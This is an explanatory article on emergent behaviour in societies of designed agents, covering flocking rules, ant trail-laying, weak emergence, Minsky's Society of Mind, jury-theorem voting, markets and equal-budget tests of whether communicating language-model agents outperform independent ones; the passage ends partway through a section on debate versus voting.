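# Emergent Behaviour in Societies of Designed Agents: Collective Capability, Detection and Control

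## What are societies of designed agents, and what counts as emergent behaviour?

A society of designed agents is a group of programs or robots, each built for a limited job, that affect one another as they work. Examples include a swarm of small robots that clears a room and a team of chatbots in which one plans a piece of software while others write and check it. Such groups can do things that no member's program describes, which researchers call emergent behaviour. Similarly, an ant colony settles on the shortest path to food although no ant sees the whole path. Interest in producing emergent behaviour on purpose grew in the 1980s, when animators and roboticists began to replace central scripts with many simple interacting parts, and Marvin Minsky proposed that a mind is a society of simple parts. Interest has grown again now that large language models, the text-generating systems behind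 chatbots, can run in groups and write to one another.

### Agents and societies

The term "agent" has no single accepted definition. Later authors most often start from what Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, called the weak notion of an agent, which is a computer system that runs without direct human intervention, communicates with other agents, responds in good time to changes around it, and takes the initiative in pursuit of goals. On a stronger notion, common in artificial intelligence, designers also build or describe the agent in terms of beliefs, intentions and obligations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) instead emphasises that an agent acts, observes the effect, and uses that feedback to adapt how it acts.

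A simulated ant that sends no messages and never changes its rules fails some of these requirements, yet such ants are central to the subject. Under a broader definition that includes them, an agent is a program or robot that senses part of its surroundings and chooses its own actions. A society of agents is a set of agents whose actions or messages affect one another, with or without a coordinator. Ten copies of a program that solve the same puzzle on separate machines are not a society unless they can affect one another, for example by reading each other's notes.

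*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) defines "society" more narrowly, as a large population of agents that reason for themselves under shared rules and pursue their own objectives, even against the group's interest. A planner, an executor and a reviewer that produce code together are therefore not a society, because all three exist only to serve one goal. Nor are trading programs that carry out fixed strategies, though the firms that run them might be. Lee and colleagues hold that no existing system fully meets this standard. The definition helps in studying conflict and governance, but it excludes the cooperative teams that engineers build in the hope that several agents will achieve more than a single agent would.

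### A flock from three rules

Every society allows description at two levels. The micro level consists of the rules and states of single agents, and the macro level of the patterns and performance of the whole. The best-known illustration comes from computer animation. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to show birds in flight without drawing a path for each one, and gave every simulated bird the same three rules, in order of urgency:

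1. Steer away from nearby flockmates to avoid a collision.
2. Match the speed and heading of nearby flockmates.
3. Steer towards the centre of the nearby flockmates.

"Nearby" means inside a sphere around the bird, and a neighbour's influence decreases with distance. Each rule produces an acceleration. Averaging these accelerations worked well enough in open air but failed in emergencies, because two opposite accelerations cancel out and the bird flies into the wall. Reynolds therefore set a fixed limit on the total acceleration the rules could contribute, and applied them in order of priority until they reached it.

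Simulated birds released at random positions draw together, line up and turn in step. Small flocks merge, and a large flock divides to pass an obstacle. The birds have no rule for forming or dividing a flock. The flock divides because each bird stays with its nearest neighbours, whichever side of the obstacle they take. Simpler designs, in which the birds follow a leader or are pulled towards one central point, cannot produce this split. An early version gave each bird more information by having it steer by the centre of the entire flock, but this made the collective behaviour worse, because widely scattered birds all converged on one spot at the same moment.

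### Novelty at the macro level

Most definitions of emergence require novelty. De Wolf and Holvoet (2005) surveyed the literature in *Emergence Versus Self-Organisation* and defined emergence as the appearance, over time, of coherent macro-level patterns that result from interactions between a system's parts at the micro level and are new with respect to the individual parts. "New" means that no part holds an explicit representation of the pattern. The pattern still has causes in the parts' interactions, so the causes of a flock can be found by studying the birds together rather than one at a time. Parts that run in parallel without interacting do not satisfy the definition.

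*Emergence* (2025), a survey that covers fields from physics to computer science, also treats novelty as the defining feature and offers a test: an emergent property is absent when the states of the parts are random. If we randomise the positions and headings of two hundred simulated birds, for example, they no longer form a flock. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which a claim of emergence requires a compressed description of the whole that still predicts its behaviour. A flock seems to meet this standard, at least over short periods, since its centre, width and heading indicate where it is going without a list of every bird.

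Writers on language models also call a single model's abilities emergent when they appear as the model, its training data or its running time grows. This is a separate topic because it involves no society of agents.

### Weak emergence

The novelty criterion doesn't specify how large the gap between the micro and macro levels is. Bedau (1997) argued in *Weak Emergence* that macro-level behaviour can follow completely from the micro level and still be emergent. Suppose the parts of a system *S* change state according to a rule *D*. A macro-level state *P* of *S* is weakly emergent if *P* can be derived from *D* and the external conditions of *S*, but only by simulation, that is, by applying *D* step by step. The external conditions are the starting state, any input from outside, and, if *D* involves chance, the outcome of each chance event. The definition therefore applies to language models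 that pick words partly at random as well as to deterministic systems.

Bedau's main example is such a grid, John Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell comes alive when exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only with two or three living neighbours. One starting pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, throws off debris and small moving shapes for 1,103 steps and then settles into a stable state that fits in a region of 51 by 109 cells. When Bedau wrote, the only known way to find this out was to run the game. Conway proved that patterns in Life can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide, for every possible starting pattern, whether the activity will ever settle.

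Weak emergence is a property of a particular state of a particular system. A grid of dead cells will obviously never produce a moving shape, but for most random grids the only way to find out is to run them. Similarly, a designer can easily foresee from the second rule that birds in a flock will line up, but has to run the model to learn exactly where a large flock will divide and how many birds will go each way, even though the model is deterministic. Simulation can also yield general knowledge. By running many random grids, one can estimate the probability that a moving shape will appear early on.

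Bedau contrasted this with strong emergence, in which a whole has causal influence over its parts that does not derive from the parts' own powers. He found that idea logically possible but "uncomfortably like magic" and of no evident use to science. Engineers do not need it, since every step a program takes follows from its code, its inputs and chance.

*Strengthening Weak Emergence* recounts the objection, made by Wilson among others, that weak emergence describes the limits of our knowledge rather than the system itself. Bedau's answer is that the definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anybody has found them, and that even an enormously fast calculator would have to go through the steps. This is convincing where a proof rules out shortcuts. For a given flock or team of chatbots there is usually no such proof, so "only by simulation" means that nobody has found a quicker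 way.

*Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, by Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, by contrast, makes the observer part of the test. A designer describes local interactions in one language, and an observer who knows the design describes the running system in another. The system counts as emergent if the link between the two descriptions is obscure enough to surprise that observer. The flock passed this test in 1987 but arguably no longer does, because the technique has become familiar in computer graphics. A robot that follows walls by combining an obstacle-avoiding routine with a wall-seeking one never passed, because anyone who knows the two routines can work out the result. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) also takes an observer-dependent approach.

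Surprise is a poor criterion for engineering, because engineers learn little about a technique from a label that disappears once people understand it. The simulated birds fly exactly as they did in 1987, whether or not they still surprise anyone. Numerical measures, such as the statistical tests in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), don't depend on an observer's surprise.

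### Emergence and self-organisation

Many authors use "emergence" and "self-organisation" as synonyms, but De Wolf and Holvoet try to separate the two. They define self-organisation as a process in which a system acquires and maintains structure without external control. The system may receive data from outside, but not instructions on how to organise. For example, a computer organises itself if it configures the driver for a newly attached device, but not if the user has to install the driver. Whether control counts as external depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A person who keeps reassigning tasks in a team of agents is an external controller if the system consists of the agents alone, but an internal one if it includes the person.

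Self-organisation and emergence can each occur without the other. If every robot in a warehouse carries a plan of the whole formation, and the robots sort themselves into it unaided, they self-organise because order increases without outside commands. The formation is not emergent, however, because each robot held the plan from the start. A group that elects one member to direct the rest by an explicit plan also self-organises without emergence. De Wolf and Holvoet give a gas as an example of emergence without self-organisation. Its volume results from attraction and repulsion among particles and is not a property of any single particle, but its order stays constant over time. A flock that forms from scattered birds and re-forms after an obstacle shows both phenomena.

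Di Marzo Serugendo, Gleizes and Karageorgos (2005), in *Self-organization in multi-agent systems*, subdivided self-organisation by the location of control. They call it strong when no central controller exists, inside or outside, and weak when one sits inside the system, like a termite queen whose chemical signal fixes how far away the workers build their arches. (This "weak" has nothing to do with Bedau's.)

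De Wolf and Holvoet list decentralised control among the characteristics of emergence. This rules out behaviour that a coordinator plans, but a society with a coordinator can still show emergent behaviour. For example, a team can follow its plan and still develop a backlog, a habit or a shared error that appears nowhere in the plan.

### What design changes

Nobody chose the rules that ants follow, but the designer of an artificial society chooses the agents, the channels through which they affect one another, and the goal that the whole should serve. An emergent result can therefore be intended, because a designer can have a result in mind without putting it in the code. *Self-Organisation and Emergence in MAS* (Di Marzo Serugendo, Gleizes and Karageorgos, 2006) reports a working definition along these lines. The system should deliver a function that a relevant user judges adequate, and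 that function is emergent if the agents' code in no way depends on knowledge of it. In one of the paper's examples, robots carry boxes between two rooms through two corridors in which they cannot pass each other. The designers don't assign a direction to either corridor, but the robots, which perceive only their local surroundings and act cooperatively, come to use each corridor for traffic in one direction.

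The goals that designers or users set for a system also let us classify its emergent behaviour as beneficial if it helps those goals, or disruptive if it harms them. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) illustrates the difference between intended and unintended effects with a mechanical watch, whose parts together show the time until one of them breaks. Reynolds saw both kinds of behaviour in one project, where his simulated flocks produced "pleasant surprises" and then, as deadlines approached, "unexpected annoyances".

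Whether an emergent pattern is beneficial or disruptive depends on whose goal it is judged against, so it can't be determined from the pattern alone. A simulated flock that splits around a tower is a success for a zoologist who wants a lifelike model, but a failure for an animator who needs all the birds on one side. The conflict is harder to settle when agents act for different users. Lee and colleagues imagine agents for well-resourced users that consistently take the scarce appointment slots on a platform. Those users get what they wanted, the other users lose out, and the platform's operator may have to cap allocations.

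### Three kinds of society

What agents can pass to one another strongly affects what can emerge in their society and how easily anyone can inspect it. Before language models, researchers usually divided agents into reactive and cognitive types, and *Levels of Emergent Behaviour in Agent Societies* (Florea, Kalisz and Olaru, 2010) examined emergent behaviour in societies of both.

Reactive agents respond to what they sense and hold no explicit plan. Simulated birds sense one another's position and velocity and exchange no other information. Artificial ants leave traces in their environment. An ant that has found food marks its way home with a chemical, which other ants follow and strengthen, and which evaporates where ants stop travelling. Coordination through such traces is called stigmergy, which Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues date to Pierre-Paul Grassé's work on termites in 1959. A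 trace conveys little more than an amount at a place, and it isn't addressed to any particular agent. The designer can read every rule, so the only difficulty is working out how the rules lead to the result.

Cognitive agents, by contrast, work with explicit plans. In the common belief-desire-intention design, the programmer gives each agent statements about the world, objectives, and a library of plans it can commit to. These agents use a formal communication language to report facts, bid for tasks or negotiate over resources. They can also share structured objects. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes a document that several agents edit through fixed operations, such as writing text at a given position or locking a section, while the document's own code handles simultaneous access. Agents can communicate only in the agreed vocabulary, which restricts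 what they can do together and makes their behaviour easier to predict and verify.

A language-model agent consists of a large language model and what van Duijn and colleagues call a harness, which is ordinary code that assembles the model's input, runs external tools such as a web search or a code interpreter, keeps track of state and repeats the cycle until the task is complete. Such agents can exchange any text, including instructions, criticism, program code and summaries of past work, without a special protocol for the content. They can work as peers, under a manager agent, or in some mixture of the two. Because text can be ambiguous, two agents may interpret the same sentence differently. A model may also state a falsehood fluently and pass it on, and the same input may produce different replies. Bădică and colleagues add that much of the behaviour comes from knowledge stored in the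 model's weights, which developers cannot look up as they could an explicit plan. They also share the suspicion that many systems marketed as multi-agent lack real autonomy or social ability and are just one language-model application split into parts.

Natural language also complicates the test of novelty. A designer can tell each agent what the team is for, so that every member holds a representation of the goal. Reaching that goal is then not emergent in De Wolf and Holvoet's sense. Anything the instructions left open can still emerge, such as who takes which job, or which name a group settles on for a thing when nobody has proposed one to all of them.

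### Capability and control

One of the two most important practical questions about these societies is whether interaction yields capability, letting agents accomplish what the same agents could not accomplish apart. Emergence alone is not evidence of this, since a flock is emergent but solves no problem unless flocking was the goal. A hundred agents that never communicate may also solve a problem that one agent would miss, simply because they make a hundred attempts. A fair test therefore has to compare the society with the same amount of computation spent without interaction.

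The other question is whether a society can notice a new pattern while the system runs, suppress it if it does harm, and exploit it if it helps. Weak emergence makes this hard because a designer cannot rule out a weakly emergent pattern by analysis before the system runs. Decentralised control makes it harder because, as De Wolf and Holvoet observe, one can directly control the actions of the parts but not the whole. To redirect a flock, one has to act on the birds, what they sense, or the space they fly in. Reynolds needed his flock to follow a film script, so he gave every bird a target point to fly towards and moved the point along the desired path, a little ahead of the flock.

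## How can competence arise from parts that lack it?

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, gave the best-known answer to this question in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He proposed that a mind consists of many small processes, none of them intelligent, and that intelligence comes from how they work together. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) traces the idea to a robot that Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students built in the late 1960s by connecting a camera to a mechanical hand. They programmed it to copy structures made of children's building blocks. No single method worked by itself. For example, the robot could rarely make out a block's shape from the camera image alone, and also needed knowledge about which objects it was likely to see.

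### Minsky's agents and agencies

Minsky's agents are much smaller than a robot or a chatbot. In the book's *Glossary and Bibliography*, he defines an agent as any part or process of the mind that is simple enough to understand by itself. An agency is a group of such parts, considered by what it accomplishes as a unit. Singh compares an agent's size to that of a simple subroutine in a computer program.

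Minsky's main example, in *The World of Blocks*, is a child who builds a tower. An agent called Builder is in charge, but the job is too complicated for it to do alone, so it calls on other agents. One of these, Add, puts one more block on the tower, and needs further agents to find a block, grasp it and move it into place. Someone watching from the outside would conclude that Builder knows how to build towers, but would find only switches that turn one another on and off if they looked inside. Minsky explains that Builder knows its job as an agency, together with the agents it calls on, but knows nothing as a single agent. The skill comes from how the parts are related, so a list of what each part does cannot explain it.

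Agents can also conflict. Suppose Builder is still adding blocks when Wrecker, an agent that knocks towers down, becomes active. Both work under an agent called Play-with-Blocks. In *Conflict*, Minsky assumes that a long dispute weakens Play-with-Blocks, so that rivals such as Play-with-Dolls can displace it. If the dispute continues, it also weakens Play, one level higher, and Eat or Sleep may take control. In the glossary, Minsky generalizes this as the "noncompromise principle", which holds that when two agencies conflict, it may be better to ignore both and hand control to an independent third. He also describes a cruder method, cross-exclusion, in which every agent in a group inhibits all the others so that only one can stay active.

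In Singh's more constructive reading of the noncompromise principle, a manager takes the conflict as a sign that the problem needs reformulating and brings in an agent with a different perspective. This differs slightly from the principle itself, since Eat can end the conflict over the tower by taking over, without improving the tower. An example in *Papert's Principle* (Minsky, 1988) fits Singh's reading. A group of agents has to judge which of two quantities is larger, and the agents Tall and Thin support opposite answers. Minsky adds an administrator that reports "more" when Tall is active, "less" when Thin is active, and nothing when both are, which leaves the decision to agents with other evidence. Averaging the two reports would have produced an answer that appearances couldn't justify.

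Singh describes several parts of the theory in enough detail to suggest a program. A K-line is an agent that switches on other agents that worked well together on an earlier problem. A difference-engine compares the present state with a description of the goal and switches on methods that reduce each difference. But Minsky left open how a system should find the right K-line for a new problem and adapt the old solution. He also left open how it should compare descriptions written in different forms, which a difference-engine needs to do to run. By 2003 few people had tried to implement much of the theory. Its rival Soar, a design for general intelligence built from a small set of basic mechanisms, had gone through a series of working versions.

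Engineers and biologists have worked out narrower mechanisms far more completely.

### Dividing a task among specialists

Builder works by division of labour. A designer splits the task into steps, assigns each step to a part that can carry it out, and specifies what each part passes on. The parts do not need to understand one another. Minsky calls it "exploitation" when one agency uses another without knowing how it works, and he considers this the usual relationship among agencies. Together the parts can build a tower, which none of them could do alone, since Grasp is unable to plan one and Builder cannot see the blocks.

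Much of the competence comes from how the task is divided among the agents, and somebody has to work out that division. Minsky insisted on checking at every step that no agent is itself intelligent. An explanation that relies on an intelligent agent resembles the nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that had a man hidden inside. A program whose "planner" module does all the difficult work fails this check, however many simple modules help it.

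Division of labour fails when the steps depend on one another in ways the designer overlooked. Minsky points out that Find might see a block that is holding up the tower, and Grasp might take it. Both agents would have done their jobs correctly. To avoid this, Find has to interpret the scene in terms of Builder's goal, so it needs some of the understanding the designer hoped to do without.

Errors also accumulate along a chain. If a task takes ten steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and nobody corrects mistakes, the whole task succeeds only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time with ten steps and 37% with a hundred. Splitting a task therefore helps only if the narrower jobs become reliable enough to make up for the extra handovers, or if some part checks the work.

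### Marks in a shared environment

Ants coordinate by stigmergy, laying and following trails of a scented chemical called pheromone, without anyone dividing up the task. In the classic test, described in *Ant Algorithms for Discrete Optimization* (Dorigo, Di Caro and Gambardella, 1999), Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues connected a nest of Argentine ants to a food source with a bridge that had two branches of equal length. At first the ants used both branches about equally, but after some oscillation most of them took the same one.

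A simple formula reproduces this result. Suppose that *U* ants have used the upper branch so far and *L* ants the lower. The next ant takes the upper branch with probability

*P* = (*U* + *k*)ʰ / [(*U* + *k*)ʰ + (*L* + *k*)ʰ]

The constant *k* determines how much traffic it takes before the marks influence the ants' choice, and *h* determines how strongly the ants favour the more heavily marked branch. Simulations matched the behaviour of real ants when *k* was about 20 and *h* about 2. The formula ignores evaporation because an experiment lasts only about an hour.

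The first ant chooses at random. If 7 of the first 10 ants take the upper branch, the next ant takes it with probability 27² / (27² + 23²), or 58%. That is less than the 70% so far, so the branch's share tends to fall early on. But if 60 of the first 100 ants have taken the upper branch, the probability is 80² / (80² + 60²), or 64%, and its share tends to grow. With *h* = 1, the same traffic would give only 57%, and the share would tend to fall.

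When the branches are equally long, the colony's choice between them is arbitrary. In *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant* (Goss, Aron and Deneubourg, 1989), the branches differed in length, and most of the ants usually ended up on the shorter one. Ants that take the short branch reach the food first, so when they start back, that branch carries more pheromone than the long one, and later ants follow it. The colony can therefore select the shorter branch without any ant measuring or comparing the two.

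The mechanism needs agents that leave marks and respond to them, surroundings that hold the marks for a while, and a process by which better solutions collect marks faster. The agents arrive at a shared choice, which depends on what makes marks build up faster. *Distributed algorithms from arboreal ants for the shortest path problem*, for instance, models turtle ants, whose trails through vegetation pass through few junctions. In the model, some ants wander off at every junction, so a path with fewer junctions loses less of its traffic.

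An agent's surroundings can help guide its behaviour even without marks. In *Do Ants Need to Estimate the Geometrical Properties of Trail Bifurcations*, researchers programmed robots only to wander and avoid obstacles. The robots' choices at forks in a network of corridors were comparable to those of Argentine ants, although nothing in the robots' program detected a fork.

The main weakness of trail-following is that a colony can get stuck on a longer route. Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues, in a 1997 review of self-organisation in social insects, note that if experimenters add a shorter branch after the ants have settled on the longer one, trail-laying alone cannot switch the colony to it, because the longer branch already carries too much pheromone. Another species, *Lasius niger*, overcomes this with individual memory. An ant on the longer branch often notices that it is heading almost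 at right angles to its goal and turns back.

Faster evaporation also helps a colony to change its choice. According to *Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates*, short-lived trails suit food sources that soon disappear, but long-lived trails are better for lasting ones. Lock-in is not inevitable in Argentine ants. *Optimisation in a natural system* describes a maze that represents every possible solution of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The ants solved it, and they adapted when the experimenters blocked some sections and opened new ones. They adapted better if they had already laid pheromone while exploring.

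A group can also be too small for competence to emerge. Termites build pillars from soil pellets soaked in pheromone, and each deposit attracts more pellets. Bonabeau and colleagues explain that with too few builders, the scent fades between visits and the termites keep dropping pellets at random. Above a critical number of builders, pillars appear even though each termite behaves the same way as before. A trial with a handful of agents may therefore reveal nothing about how a thousand would behave.

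The way individuals respond strongly affects what a colony does. A honeybee that returns from a good nectar source is likely to dance, which recruits others, and one that returns from a poor source is likely to abandon it. Each rule concerns a single source, but together they direct the colony to the better one. Bonabeau and colleagues report that when two sources are identical, the bees use both equally. Ants at the double bridge, by contrast, abandon one of two equally good branches.

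Researchers fitted the bridge formula to the behaviour of whole colonies, so it need not describe the rule each ant follows. Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012) studied individual ants in *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants (Linepithema humile)*. They filmed ants in an empty arena, estimated the pheromone at each point from the number of ants that had passed, and analysed about 600,000 tracked movements. An ant's average turn was proportional to the difference between the pheromone on its left and right, divided by the sum of the two. That corresponds to *h* = 1, which earlier researchers had thought too weak to produce a common choice.

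Perna and colleagues resolved the contradiction by accounting for the ants' unsteady walk. An ant approaching a fork takes many steps, each with a slight bias towards the stronger scent and a lot of random scatter. Over *t* steps, the effect of the bias grows in proportion to *t*, but the scatter grows only in proportion to √*t*. By the time the ant reaches the fork, a small difference in scent has become a considerable preference. In their simulations of the bridge, about 70% of the ants ended up on one branch. A designer can therefore produce the group behaviour with more than one individual rule, but cannot tell which rule the members follow by watching the group.

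Programs based on ants add features that real ants lack. One standard application is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Simulated ants build tours step by step, preferring links with more artificial pheromone, and in many versions they deposit more pheromone on shorter tours. Dorigo and colleagues warn of premature convergence, in which a mediocre solution takes over because of early luck, though evaporation and random choices counteract this. They also acknowledge that a single artificial ant can find a solution, though probably a poor one, and that many versions improve the ants' tours with conventional optimisation. The quality of the final tour therefore doesn't measure how much the ants' interaction contributed.

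### Independent judgements

Ants at the bridge influence one another, so an early accident can decide the outcome. A vote avoids this if every voter judges alone. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 when a majority is more reliable than its members. His jury theorem concerns a question with two possible answers and an odd number *n* of voters, each of whom is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that exactly *j* of them are right is C(*n*, *j*) · *p*ʲ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* voters out of *n*. The sum of these terms for every *j* above *n*/2 is the probability that the majority is right. If *p* is more than one half, this probability rises towards 1 as *n* grows.

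If three voters are each independently right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. This rises to 75.3% with 11 voters and 97.9% with 101, for the same reason as with the unsteady ants. With 11 voters, the correct answer leads by 2.2 votes on average, but chance typically moves that lead by 3.2 votes in either direction. With 101 voters, the average lead is 20.2 votes and the typical deviation is only 9.8.

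The theorem also implies that when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority vote among 11 voters is right 24.7% of the time, and among 101 voters only 2.1%.

Independence is the harder condition to meet, and how it fails matters. In one hypothetical case, all the voters repeat the answer of a single common source on one third of the questions, and that source is right 60% of the time. They judge the other questions independently, also with 60% accuracy. In a second case, the voters never copy anyone, but the same third of the questions misleads them all. Each voter is right 20% of the time on those questions and 80% of the time on the rest. A single voter's overall accuracy is 60% in both cases.

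| Voters' errors | 1 voter | 11 voters | 101 voters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60% | 75.3% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Common source on a third of questions | 60% | 70.2% | 85.3% | 86.7% |
| A third of questions mislead everyone | 60% | 66.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

When a third of the questions mislead everyone, 90 extra voters add less than half a percentage point. The correlation between any two voters is one third in both correlated cases, yet the ceilings are 20 points apart, so a designer cannot work out how much a larger vote will help just from how often pairs of agents err together. Copies of one language model are trained on the same data, so many of the same questions probably mislead them, even when they exchange no messages.

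A vote combines separate attempts at the same question into a single answer, which is more reliable than any one attempt if the voters are better than chance and don't share their mistakes. A vote cannot produce an answer that no voter proposed. It also works only when answers can be counted, which is easy for a yes-or-no question and hard for a design or an essay.

Voting can, however, make long chains more reliable. If three independent agents carry out each of the ten steps mentioned earlier, and the majority result goes forward, reliability rises from 95% to 99.3% per step and from 60% to 93% for the whole task, with three times the work. A vote among separate runs is also a standard baseline for measuring how much teams of language-model agents gain from conversation.

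### Shared workspaces and markets

Some problems need different kinds of knowledge in an order that nobody can fix in advance. A blackboard system handles such problems with a shared store of partial results, the blackboard, and a set of programs called knowledge sources that monitor it. When an entry appears that a knowledge source can use, that source becomes a candidate to run, and a controller chooses which candidate runs next. Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program built at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s, worked this way. Some of its knowledge sources proposed words from sounds, others proposed phrases from words, and a plausible phrase could support a doubtful word.

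A blackboard system takes a set of specialists and a format they can all read, and assembles a solution in whatever order the evidence allows. Singh identifies control as the serious difficulty, because something has to choose among many possible contributions. He adds that most agents in a large and varied society would not understand one another's entries, and that their contributions would often conflict. In 2003 he knew of no blackboard system with even hundreds of agents. Language-model agents largely remove the problem of format, since each can read what the others write. Control remains a problem, and it gets harder as the number of entries grows.

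In a market, agents bid for tasks instead of having a controller assign them. In the contract net protocol, which Reid Smith published in 1980, an agent with a task to delegate announces it to the others. Capable agents reply with bids describing their suitability, and the announcing agent awards the contract to the best bidder. The winner may split the task and announce the pieces in the same way. No agent needs a complete list of who can do what, because each judges its own abilities and workload.

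Bidding can fail when agents misjudge their abilities, because the contract tends to go to the one that overestimates itself most. Agents that serve different owners may also exaggerate on purpose. Bohte and La Poutré, in *Emergent Intelligence in Competitive Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore call for incentive-compatible rules, under which each agent improves the whole system by pursuing its own reward. A standard example is an auction that awards a delivery to the lowest bidder but pays it the second-lowest bid. Suppose three trucks could carry a load at costs of 100, 120 and 150 euros. If all bid their true costs, the first truck wins and receives 120. Bidding 110 would not change its payment, and bidding 130 would lose it the job.

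Bohte and La Poutré designed a market in which a software agent in each truck keeps bidding for loads. As the agents got better at anticipating loads for their own profit, the whole market became more efficient and transport costs fell, though the article gives no figures. In another of their systems, advertising agents bid for a customer's attention, so only the most relevant advertisements appear. A market suits both cases because a load or a moment of attention is a separate item whose value a bidder can estimate. Bidding sensibly on one chapter of a report is much harder when the other chapters haven't been written.

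### Hillis's objection

In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden*, W. Daniel Hillis (1988) objected that a builder cannot learn from the concept of emergence alone how to construct an intelligent system or why it would work. Hillis had designed the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 65,536 processors, so he was not against building things from many small parts. He was arguing against the hope that a large enough network of randomly connected artificial neurons would spontaneously begin to think. He wrote that this idea appeals to people because it would allow them to build intelligence without first understanding it.

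He is right about the concept. Calling the ants' choice of a branch "emergent" doesn't tell anyone how fast the pheromone should evaporate. But the particular mechanisms do give guidance, and the best evidence is that they help when something goes wrong. A programmer whose simulated ants all settle on a mediocre tour can increase evaporation or randomness. Someone whose voting agents perform poorly can check whether each is better than chance, and on which questions they fail together. But the quality of this guidance varies. The jury theorem has been proved, while in 1999 Dorigo and colleagues noted that nobody had proved in general that pheromone-following finds the shortest path.

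Hillis himself gave two examples in which people achieved a lot with a little understanding. In one, simulated particles that move at one speed on a hexagonal grid and bounce off one another like billiard balls reproduce the whirlpools and turbulence of real fluids, although real molecules behave quite differently. He noted that physicists who knew a lot about fluids had chosen which features to keep. The other was a program that evolved methods for sorting numbers. It started with a large population of candidate methods, let the fast and accurate ones survive, and combined and mutated them over tens of thousands of generations. The evolved methods were very efficient, but Hillis did not understand in detail how they worked, and he admitted that if the experiment had failed he would have had little idea how to fix it. He could do without that understanding because he could reliably test whether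 a list was sorted.

These mechanisms work only after someone has put the problem into a suitable form. A trail needs a problem laid out as a set of paths, a vote needs answers that can be counted, and a market needs separate tasks whose costs can be estimated. Routing, scheduling and classification already come in roughly these forms, but understanding a scene and holding a conversation do not. Minsky and Papert's block-building robot took hundreds of small programs, and in *Easy Things Are Hard* Minsky recalls that the project left them wondering whether even a thousand "microskills" would enable a child to fill a pail with sand. Minsky proposed adding managers with knowledge of which method suits which situation. Singh also thought that large societies would need more of this managerial knowledge, and the older literature has fewer design rules for it than for any other part.

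Hillis guessed that an emergent system would provide only a base on which intelligence could grow, and that people would have to teach it human knowledge much as they teach a child. Language-model agents fit this guess better than they fit Minsky's picture. Before they exchange any messages, they gain broad knowledge from training on human text, along with some ability to split up a vague task, interpret another agent's notes and choose a method. A society of such agents can therefore take on work that no ant algorithm could represent. But because the agents already have some competence, the society's successes alone are not evidence that interaction produced competence.

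## Do communicating agents beat the same computation spent on agents working alone?

Reports of successful teams of language-model agents often compare the team with one agent that makes a single attempt, which takes much less computation. Suppose five agents debate a question for three rounds, and each agent reads the other four's latest answers in the second and third rounds. The debate takes 15 calls to the model, and the reading adds more computation. A formula in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's *PACE* (2026) implies that the debate uses as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as 35 separate attempts if the question and each answer are equally long. A fair comparison would therefore give the same amount of computation to agents that don't communicate.

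Without communication, the same computation can let one agent think for longer or several agents answer independently and take a majority vote. Researchers also measure pass@*n*, the probability that at least one of *n* independent attempts is correct.

Pass@n, the chance that at least one of n attempts is right, can be far higher than the accuracy of a vote. Among 11 independent voters who are each right 40% of the time, at least one is right 99.6% of the time, but the majority is right only about a quarter of the time. The higher figure is useful only if somebody can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. A programmer who can run tests on every attempt often can. When nobody can, as with a patient who has 11 conflicting diagnoses, the vote is the realistic baseline for communicating agents.

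Sajjadi Mohammadabadi adds a rule for comparisons in which the team and the agents working alone use different amounts of computation. A better result from the team shows that communication helps only if the agents working alone used at least as much computation. If they match the team's result with no more computation than it used, the comparison shows that communication doesn't help.

### The equal-budget ladder

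He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, combine these comparisons into an "equal-budget ladder". They first express a team's cost as a number of lone agents. If the team generates *k* tokens on a task and one agent working alone generates *c* on average, the team's budget is *n* = *k*/*c* agents. The team then reaches:

1. level 1 if it is more accurate than one agent,
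2. level 2 if it is also more accurate than a majority vote of *n* independent agents,
3. level 3 if it also exceeds pass@n.

No method of choosing among *n* independent answers can exceed pass@n, the probability that at least one of them is right, because it can choose a right answer only if there is one. This limit applies to a vote, to a rule that weighs the agents' confidence, and to a judge that reads all their reasoning. A team at level 3 must therefore have found correct answers that its members would not have found separately.

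The easier the task, the less room a team has to improve on pass@n. If one agent answers a question correctly with probability *p*, then pass@n for that question is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With four agents, this is only 18.5% when *p* is 0.05, but 99.2% when *p* is 0.7, which leaves less than one percentage point to gain from cooperation.

The ladder slightly favours talkative teams, because the budget counts the text that agents generate but not the text that they read.

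### Discussing a question that everyone can see

The results are worst for teams whose members all start with the same question and the same information. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested debates among five agents on 14 combinations of model and benchmark. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's calculation from their data, a single run averaged 67.0% accuracy and the debates averaged 71.5%. A majority vote averaged 74.7% using the answers that the same five agents gave before they read one another's, so on average the teams would have done better to vote without discussion.

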